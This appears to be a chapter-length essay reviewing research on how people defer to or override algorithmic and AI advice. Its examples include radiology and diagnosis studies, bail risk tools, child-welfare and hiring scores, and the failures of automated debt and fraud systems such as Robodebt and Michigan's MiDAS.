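The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight, while many of those in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment followed its wrong suggestions. Both results are possible because people who give advice too little weight are still influenced by it when it is wrong. The experiments also presented the advice differently. Agarwal and colleagues showed probabilities from a real system. Dratsch and colleagues showed a single category, after ten correct suggestions in a row had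 given the radiologists reason to trust the AI.

### Beating the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

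The combination's success depended on who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments in their sample used the same design and equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
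|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people were barely better than chance, and their final answers were 4 points less accurate than the AI's. If they overrode a fifth of its answers, the AI must have been right in 60% of those cases. On birds, people must have changed at least 17% of the AI's answers, mostly for the better, to raise accuracy by 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That seems plausible, although their data show only that the two are correlated.

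The results count against the idea that a human reviewer automatically improves a good system, but they do not show that organisations should always remove the person. An organisation often does not know in advance whether the person or the system is better, and the experiments scored only what the researchers chose to measure. Combinations of people and AI also did better on tasks such as writing, where each can do different parts of the work, than on choosing between fixed options.

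With more recent AI, people and AI together still do worse on average than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and by late October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, with a pooled difference of 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two, with a pooled difference of 0.35. Results varied very widely between experiments, and the researchers did only small checks of the agents' work.

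People can still add something useful. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Pooling diagnoses from people and AI models gave more accurate results than either could alone, because people and models made different mistakes. Some of this benefit disappears when a doctor sees the AI's answer first and starts to repeat its mistakes.

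### Conversations with language models

A risk score is just a number, but a language model can also generate arguments for its answer. Those arguments could help people check the answer, or they could make a wrong answer more convincing.

In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had refined the prompt for that test, so some of its lead may have come from better prompting rather than from doctors ignoring good answers. In a 2025 trial with 92 doctors, the same group reported that GPT-4 improved decisions about managing patients' care by about 6.5 points.

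In a trial in Pakistan, reported in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong advice from AI affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The 44 doctors had all completed a course on using AI, and all could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For one group, the researchers had put errors into three of the recommendations. That group averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors whose recommendations contained no deliberate errors, so the training evidently did not fully protect them from bad advice.

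Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. The term is close to "deference" but also implies that the person has stopped reasoning. In experiments they reported in 2026, 1,372 people worked on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some could ask an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered accuracy by about 15 points when they were wrong. People who used the assistant also became more confident, even after it had misled them.

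If those effects stayed the same, the assistant would improve people's average score as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, since $25p=15(1-p)$ when $p=0.375$. Current models are right far more often than that on puzzles of this kind. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people are thinking than of whether their answers get worse. Even the evidence about thinking needs careful interpretation, because someone who accepts a usually reliable source's answer to a puzzle may be using their time sensibly.

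A little extra work also discourages people from checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to review figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Workers who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong figures than workers who only had to flag errors. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Paying for accuracy made no consistent difference.

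### What reconciles aversion with appreciation

Studies of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their titles suggest. The clearest difference between them is whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues' participants had not, and neither had Dietvorst and colleagues' comparison groups. Those groups also tended to choose the model or were about evenly split. People may therefore trust a new system too much at first and too little after seeing it make a few errors.

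Deference also depends on the alternative to the algorithm. People who choose themselves over a model may be overconfident rather than hostile to machines, which would explain why 88% preferred the algorithm to a stranger but only 66% preferred it to themselves. The form of the choice matters too. Dietvorst and colleagues made people accept or reject all of the model's forecasts, whereas studies that measure weight of advice let people move part of the way towards the advice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

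The effect of expertise varies. The national-security professionals ignored good advice, while experienced radiologists resisted bad advice better than beginners did. Both groups may have relied more on their own judgement. That helps only when their judgement is better than the advice, so we cannot say whether experts use advice well without knowing how good they are at the task.

The type of task also matters. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred recommendations of books, films and jokes from friends to those from software, which is reasonable because a friend may know what someone finds funny. People seem more willing to use an algorithm when there is a correct answer, although in the experiment on romantic attraction they also used one for quite personal questions.

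Aversion and appreciation are both about whose opinion people prefer, but much automation bias concerns attention. The students in the flight simulator were busy with a joystick, and they missed events because they had stopped watching the gauges. Someone who disliked the computer could do the same. Time pressure probably makes this worse, since checking takes time. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people stick more closely to an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. Shaw and Nave found that time pressure reduced people's accuracy, but people with more time still made errors by following the assistant.

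### What the experiments leave out

Most experiments are short. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use. A nurse may respond to every alert in the first week and dismiss most of them by the tenth, while a doctor may stop checking an AI's answers after finding the first hundred correct. A one-hour session could miss both changes, so it may overestimate or underestimate deference in the workplace.

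Some trials give the same person AI advice on some cases but not others. A doctor who learns from the advice may handle later unaided cases differently, so the comparison no longer shows how they would have decided without the AI.

Researchers often set the error rate high enough to study wrong advice in a short session. Wrong advice made up 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of one group's recommendations in the Pakistani trial. If people follow 65% of wrong instructions and a real system is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, they would make 1.3 errors per 100 cases by following it. But people may follow more than 65% of wrong instructions when errors are that rare, because they have little reason to stay alert. These experiments can show that people follow bad advice, but they don't directly estimate how much harm that does in an ordinary office.

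Many participants in these experiments are paid online workers. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which such workers made decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described the components of their payment scheme, 41 mentioned only a flat payment, so careless answers did not reduce a worker's pay. Kaur and colleagues warn that money may motivate these workers more than the supposed importance of the decision. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, online workers gained less from AI than other participants, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant difference.

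Participants also usually see the same facts as the software. This makes their decisions easy to score, but it removes one of the best reasons to override a recommendation, which is knowing something the software doesn't. People judging a stranger's weight from a photograph have no extra information like the screener's knowledge about the cousin on the sofa. The radiologists who received clinical histories are an exception, and the histories helped them.

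Finally, these participants have no manager counting their overrides, and nobody will blame them if a child comes to harm. Such pressure can make people follow software even when they do not believe its recommendation, as it did with some of the Allegheny staff. Experiments with anonymous volunteers will usually not capture this effect.

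## What happens when judges, caseworkers and recruiters are given scores?

Kentucky adopted risk scores early, and in 2011 a new state law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied what followed in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Unlike most experiments, her study covered judges who had settled habits, were deciding about real defendants, and could be blamed by the public for releasing the wrong person.

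In the months after the change, the share of people whom judges released without bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), with a larger rise among people the tool rated as low or moderate risk. But judges "were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

The number of people released before trial rose only slightly, presumably because many of those who no longer had to post bail would have managed to pay it. Missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for differing regional trends. The main weakness of this kind of study is that other things in the state may have changed along with the law. This matters less for the finding that the effect faded, because risk assessment was still mandatory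 while the judges gradually returned to their earlier practices.

### Two trials of the same tool

Randomised trials avoid the problem of comparing different years. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and several colleagues ran a series of them on the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning the scores into a recommendation, so defendants with the same scores can get different recommendations in different places.

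In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner saw the PSA report in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives interim figures for 1,891 first arrests there. In Utah, judges decided from files on a screen, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. They read the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, looked up criminal records if they wanted to, and saw the PSA report in about half of cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for 9,855 of these cases. In the table, "simple release" means release without depositing money.

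| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Tool advised against simple release | 36% | 35% |
| Official required cash bail, without seeing the advice | 25% | 82% |
| Official required cash bail, after seeing the advice | 26% | 76% |
| Official and tool agreed, without seeing the advice | 70% | 42% |
| Official and tool agreed, after seeing the advice | 76% | 48% |

The commissioner in Dane County was more lenient than the tool, and the judges in Utah were far harsher. In both places, seeing the tool's advice raised agreement with it by about 6 percentage points. When the tool recommended simple release, Utah's judges still demanded bail in 72% of cases if they saw the recommendation, compared with 80% if they did not. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, similarly concludes that such tools have so far changed bail and sentencing decisions only modestly,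 if at all.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report on Dane County, describes larger changes for some defendants. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, the commissioner released 45% on a signature alone when the PSA report was available and 58% when it was not. Yet 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

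They suggest two reasons. The PSA did not separate risky from safe defendants very well in Dane County, and bail itself hardly changed how people behaved. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a simple release but not after having to post a small sum. If the tool changes the decision for 13 defendants out of 100, and bail would deter 5% of those 13, the change prevents fewer than one offence. A trial could easily miss an effect that small. The trial also gives little evidence about whether the commissioner or the tool had better judgement, because neither could change the outcomes much.

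Ben-Michael and colleagues compared errors instead, counting one whenever the commissioner demanded bail from someone who would have behaved well or gave a simple release to someone who would not have. Seeing the PSA did not change the commissioner's error rate. For missed court dates and violent crime, the tool's recommendations contained more errors than the commissioner's decisions. A large language model also did worse than the commissioner.

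The formula did worse partly because the local framework was so strict. Only about 5% of the defendants went on to commit a violent offence, so anyone who demands bail from 36% must be wrong about at least 31% of all defendants by this count, even if they pick out every violent offender. The commissioner, who demanded bail from 25%, could have been wrong about as few as 20%. A framework that turned the same scores into milder advice might have done much better.

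In their 2026 analysis of the Utah trial, Imai and colleagues question whether a risk score measures what a judge needs to know. They divide defendants into people who would offend whatever the judge decided, people who would not offend in any case, people who would offend only if released without bail, and people who would offend only if bail were demanded. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of offending if released without bail. Bail would reduce one's risk to 10% and leave the other's at 30%. Both would get the same risk score, although the judge has a reason to demand bail only from the first.

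Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah therefore depended on how the researchers weighed different mistakes. Seeing it made judges more lenient, so decisions made with it tended to look better when the researchers treated bail as more harmful. For many combinations of weights, the data did not show whether decisions were better with or without the PSA. The analysis also assumes that the researchers saw everything the judges saw. That is believable when judges work from a file, but it means that these judges had no chance to use the kind of knowledge that critics of scores most want to protect.

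### Recommendations as protection from blame

A judge may read in the newspaper about a new crime by somebody they released, but will probably never find out that they jailed somebody needlessly. Judges therefore lean towards caution to avoid blame, and a recommendation can change how much blame they expect.

The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The risk predictions behind the recommendations stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright thinks the recommendations reduced the consequences judges faced for mistakes, because they could say they had followed official advice.

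The threshold rule from the economists' account of judgement shows how this could work. Let $p$ be the probability of harm if the judge releases a defendant, $H$ the cost of that harm to the public, $c$ the cost of jailing the defendant and $b$ the blame that the judge would suffer for the harm. A judge who counts blame as a cost will jail the defendant when

$$p > \frac{c}{H+b}.$$

Set $c=1$ and $H=4$. A judge who expected no blame ($b=0$) would jail anyone whose risk was above 25%. If $b=4$, the threshold falls to 12.5%, and a defendant with a 15% risk goes to jail. If a recommendation to release reduces $b$ to 1, the threshold rises to 20% and the same defendant goes free, although nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

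Blame can also have the opposite effect. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who treats a recommendation as a default and is reluctant to depart from it, like a judge who hesitates to overrule a high-risk assessment. If a warning raised $b$ to 6 in the example, the threshold would drop to 10%. Some of the Allegheny screeners who sent cases to investigation against their own judgement were probably in this position. An official may defer to software without trusting it at all, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what they believe.

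Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient default with harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was White, according to a study by Albright summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). In that study, discretion increased the racial gap in detention. This seems to conflict with Stevenson's finding of no effect on the gap, but the two studies may partly be measuring different things, because Stevenson's null result appears only after an adjustment for regional trends, while Albright compared how judges treated similar defendants. Neither result supports the idea that keeping a judge in charge protects people from an unfair tool.

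### The few judges whose overrides helped

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on whether overrides make decisions more accurate. It covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for the 16% of cases with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode more than half of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations.

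A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both predict it equally well, because she releases more defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or get arrested. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge has chosen worse than the tool.

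This judge jailed some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants, so the comparison is subject to the selective-labels problem. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. They looked at how misconduct among low-scoring defendants changed from the strictest judges to the most lenient, and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released every low-scoring defendant. Without using the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool. Several ways of drawing the trend gave similar answers.

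On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done no worse if they had picked the cases to override at random. The remaining 10% beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges are hard to identify. They overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They had similar politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court that monitored only how often each judge overrode the tool could not tell which judges should keep their discretion.

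Private information seems to explain the difference between the two groups. Angelova and colleagues modelled the judges' release decisions using the same facts as the tool. The weaker judges did worse than the model, like most people in Dawes's examples. The better judges beat it, so whatever they added to the tool's facts must have been useful.

Angelova and colleagues' survey of the judges gives some idea of what the better ones were adding. In deciding whether to set monetary bail, the better judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. Court records show that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating risk factors, which predict more.

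The weaker judges also reacted badly to vivid events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for serious violence while on pretrial release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. A judge can learn the wrong thing from feedback because they remember the one failure that reaches the courtroom and never hear about the hundreds of releases that went well.

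Judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was a video call that usually lasted less than five minutes, so the study does not show that a good judge can read a defendant's face. The private information was mostly in written notes, such as a note that a defendant was homeless or that a pretrial officer suspected mental illness. It was private only in that the tool did not use it, and software that could read the notes might use it too. By contrast, the screener who learned about a visiting cousin by asking had information that was not in any report.

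### What screeners added to the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that when a software fault gave the Allegheny hotline some wrong scores, screeners were somewhat less likely to follow them. This is better evidence of skill than a high override rate would be, because the screeners did not know which scores were wrong. They could check the records themselves and knew what the caller had said, but we cannot tell from the study which of these alerted them. They still followed many mistaken recommendations.

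Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied racial disparities at the same hotline in 2022. Lee and colleagues report that Cheng's team estimated the gap between the shares of Black and White children whose cases were investigated would have been 20 percentage points if the county had followed the tool alone. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The first figure is hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide alone. The smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean the decisions were more accurate, because the study does not establish how many children in each group needed a visit. It does show that workers' discretion reduced a disparity in Pittsburgh, whereas judges' discretion increased one in Kentucky.

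The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, in which teams of American child-protection workers saw a risk score for some reports and not for others. Hospital visits for injuries fell by roughly 30% among children whose reports came with a score. The workers' notes suggest that having a summary of the family's history let them give more attention to the allegation itself. They did not achieve the reduction by following the score closely.

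If that explanation is right, the score helped by combining hundreds of old records, which people do badly, and this left the workers more time to discuss what the software had no data on. The trial also measured injuries, which are a harm in themselves. Some of the Allegheny evidence is weaker because it relies on children's removal from home, a decision made by the same system that uses the score. But injuries that need hospital treatment are rare even among children in these reports, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The explanation is less certain than the result, because the researchers randomised access to the score and not what the workers talked about.

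*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why scores do not always free attention in this way. The researchers spent eight months at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, where they attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people about four scoring tools. They concluded that an algorithm can support caseworkers' discretion when the agency's procedures also support it, but that relying too heavily on algorithms to serve those procedures can damage that discretion. A caseworker who has to complete a score to satisfy an administrator has another form to fill in and may have less time for the family.

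### Hiring and university admissions

Hiring managers have more freedom than bail judges, and their interests sometimes differ from the firm's. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they chose. The researchers counted it as an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

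Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse staff, judged mainly by how long people stayed in the job. We would expect the opposite if they had made exceptions because they noticed something valuable in an interview. Angelova and colleagues cite this as a sign that discretion may make hiring less accurate. One possible reason is that a manager with an empty shift may want somebody who can start on Monday, while the firm wants somebody who will stay for a year.

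The firms did not assign managers to branches at random, so part of the pattern could reflect places where good staff are hard to keep. The researchers did try to compare managers who faced similar applicants. The finding also concerns managers who made many exceptions, so someone who makes one exception a year could still be right about it.

Keeping recruiters alert may be as important as giving them good advice. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. Experienced recruiters accounted for this effect, perhaps because they had something to contribute when they could not rely on the software. But a recruiter who compensates for weak advice may still choose worse candidates than one who has good advice and stays alert, so the finding is not a reason to buy bad software.

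Lee and colleagues tested whether scores influenced admissions officers at a highly selective American university. It would have been unethical to give some of the 19,545 applicants a worse score on purpose, so the researchers trained two about equally accurate models and randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. Both models predicted admission from the university's past decisions and rated each applicant from 1 to 10. Their ratings differed for 73% of applicants, and the average difference across the whole pool was 1.5 points.

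Officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher of two differing scores and about 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the university's choice of model had little effect on the officers' decisions.

That conclusion is a little too reassuring, because so few applicants are admitted. The study rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but a rise from 4% to 5% would still increase an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter. The results could also mean that the officers ignored the scores, or that they used them but sensibly disregarded small differences. The university had told them to treat the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. An office with a firm cut-off would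 probably have got a different result.

The experiment also does not show whether the officers chose well. The models predicted what the same office would have done in earlier years, so an officer who disagreed with a score was disagreeing with the office's past practice. The officer might have been mistaken, or might have been exercising the judgement that officers are employed to exercise.

### Working around the score

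Scores do not always affect decisions. In fieldwork published in 2017, the sociologist Angèle Christin found that people in American criminal courts often resisted risk scores by stalling, gaming the tools or criticising them openly. Managers described the tools as central to the court's work, but the intended users often gave them little attention.

Christin later combined her observations of a court with Sarah Brayne's research in a large urban police department. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the resulting 2021 article, professionals put up substantial resistance, and where they did adopt the tools, discretion tended to move to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation rather than disappear. This kind of fieldwork can reveal what people do to a score before it appears in a database, which a study of court records would miss. It cannot establish how common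 the practice is elsewhere, or whether defendants end up better or worse off.

In the bail system that Angelova and colleagues studied, some discretion was exercised before the judge saw a case. A pretrial officer could, with a supervisor's approval, recommend overriding the tool, and officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. A researcher who looked only at the judge's decision would miss this earlier judgement, made by someone the defendant may never have heard of. The officer had to put the recommendation in the report, whereas an official who adjusts an entry on a form until the score looks right leaves no such record.

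Software does not always replace judgement with procedure, because staff can work around it. An office can appear to follow a formula while its staff go on deciding as before. This protects practical judgement if the staff are competent, but it also hides their reasons from the people affected, whereas Weber's officials had to give reasons that others could dispute.

### Is rejecting a score good judgement?

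Professionals in these studies resisted software far more than many laboratory participants did. Students in the flight simulator followed about two-thirds of the computer's wrong instructions, while judges in Utah rejected most of the tool's recommendations for simple release. The judges had their own routines and sources of information, and following the tool would have meant releasing many more people than usual. Professionals deferred more often when their office made the recommendation a default or counted overrides, as Allegheny did. The setting probably affects deference at least as much as any general tendency to trust machines does.

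Kentucky's fading effect resembles algorithm aversion, but we can't identify the cause from the decline alone. Judges may also have returned to old habits once the reform was no longer new, or become cautious after someone they had released committed a crime.

Frequent rejection of recommendations can come from expertise or from a lack of it, so it is not evidence of skill. *Judging Risk*, an article on how judges use risk assessments, describes a lawsuit over bail in Harris County, Texas, where judges departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. A federal judge found that the county's system produced arbitrary decisions, and an appeals court upheld the order against it. Angelova and colleagues cite research on patients with an irregular heartbeat in which most of the doctors' departures from medical guidelines had no measurable justification.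 They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, possibly because they knew more.

People sometimes use knowledge that the algorithm lacks, and nobody can say whether it helps. Lee and colleagues describe a trial of a student-advising programme at Georgia State University, in which researchers estimated that advisers plausibly chose about two-thirds of their interventions on the basis of facts outside the algorithm. To find out whether those facts improved the advisers' choices, researchers would have to compare the students the advisers picked with those the algorithm would have picked, as Angelova and colleagues did with defendants.

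Even that comparison works only when everyone agrees on the decision's purpose. The law in the mid-Atlantic city required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so a judge whose overrides increased misconduct was failing by the law's standard. Sentencing has more than one purpose. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores in felony sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they used the scores less over time, and the hoped-for gains in public safety did not appear.

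Part of the reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who scored high because young people reoffend more. Measured by later crimes, the judges would have done better to follow the tool. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the view that a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old who does the same thing. A judge can accept that the nineteen-year-old is more likely to reoffend and still think he deserves the shorter sentence. Data on reoffending can be used to estimate how many more crimes follow from this leniency, but not to decide whether it is justified.

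## What happened where officials' judgement was taken out?

Judges, screeners and recruiters who see a score can usually reject it. But in the 2010s, welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan used software to accuse people of owing money before any official had looked at their cases. Dutch officials still checked cases, but under a rule that gave them almost no room to forgive a mistake. All three governments later agreed to compensate people affected.

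### From the counter to the design office

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called public employees "street-level bureaucrats" if they deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, as welfare workers and police officers do. The law may say that a student gets a larger grant if her parents are unwilling to pay, but an official has to decide whether a particular student's parents are unwilling. Lipsky argued that such decisions, and the routines officials invent to handle their workload, effectively become the policy.

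*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how street-level bureaucrats disappeared from the Dutch student-grants office. Officials once decided who deserved a grant and how large it should be. They knew most of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. The first computers, in the 1960s, only stored records and printed letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, software decided the cases and staff typed in the forms, an arrangement Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that followed, students entered their own data, and the remaining staff maintained the software or answered questions. An official looked at a student's case only if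 the student objected.

Discretion remained, because somebody had to interpret the law to turn it into code. The designers of the grants software interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected.

Some discretion also stays with staff. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state monopoly, where strict rules covered nearly everything in the factories except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could fix those, which gave them a good deal of power. Pääkkönen and colleagues expect discretion to collect in the same way wherever an algorithm leaves something uncertain.

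### Robodebt and the averaging error

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's figures come from employers and may cover a whole year, so a mismatch with what somebody told the welfare department does not prove that they were overpaid. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the official inquiry's overview, the department's officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches each year. An officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, require the employer to provide details of the payments.

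Robodebt removed that step. Software found the mismatches and sent letters telling people to explain them online. If someone did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given and raised a debt. After pilots in 2015, the department introduced the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week.

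Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year without saying when she left. Averaging assigns her

$$\frac{13\times 2{,}000+13\times 0}{26}=1{,}000$$

dollars in every fortnight, including those in which she had no income. To keep the sums simple, say that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$150, so the software concludes that the woman received A$450 too much each fortnight:

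$$13\times 450=5{,}850.$$

The department demands A$6,435, including the scheme's 10% penalty, from someone who owes nothing. The employer's figure is accurate, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. Averaging would have worked if she had earned the same amount all year, or if the employer had given the date she left.

An officer could have cleared this up by asking when the job ended. Asking that takes very little practical judgement, so Robodebt is better evidence that someone should be there to ask questions than that officials need the rarer skill of seeing when a rule does not fit.

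The woman could correct the record herself if she still had her payslips. But the department was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, and its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Its staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

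The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged figures could not prove a debt without further evidence. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

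### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. Fraud requires intent, so staff would ordinarily have had to consider whether a wrong entry was an honest mistake. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised claimants' allegations that the system sent questionnaires to their online accounts and automatically found fraud if they did not answer in time. Government Technology describes penalties of four times the disputed amount, which the state collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

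Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases and that a state review found the system wrong in 93% of the cases examined. Of those 22,427 cases, 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

The software had decided these cases alone. Staff had some involvement in roughly 28,000 others, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5% of those. Staff involvement may not explain the difference between 93% and 47.5%, because the agency did not assign cases to people or software at random, and the cases that staff handled may have been stronger.

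In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefit, much as Robodebt did with fortnights. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20%. Some people whose findings the agency reversed may have committed fraud, because it also reversed findings when employers failed to provide weekly figures. But it had accused these people without the evidence to support it.

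In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their right to due process, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare allowance, which began in 2005, never had an official who could make exceptions. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, traces this to the cabinet's refusal to include a hardship clause, which would have let the tax authority depart from the rules in extreme cases. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had recommended the clause in 2004. The cabinet in effect argued that an office handling so many payments had to work mechanically.

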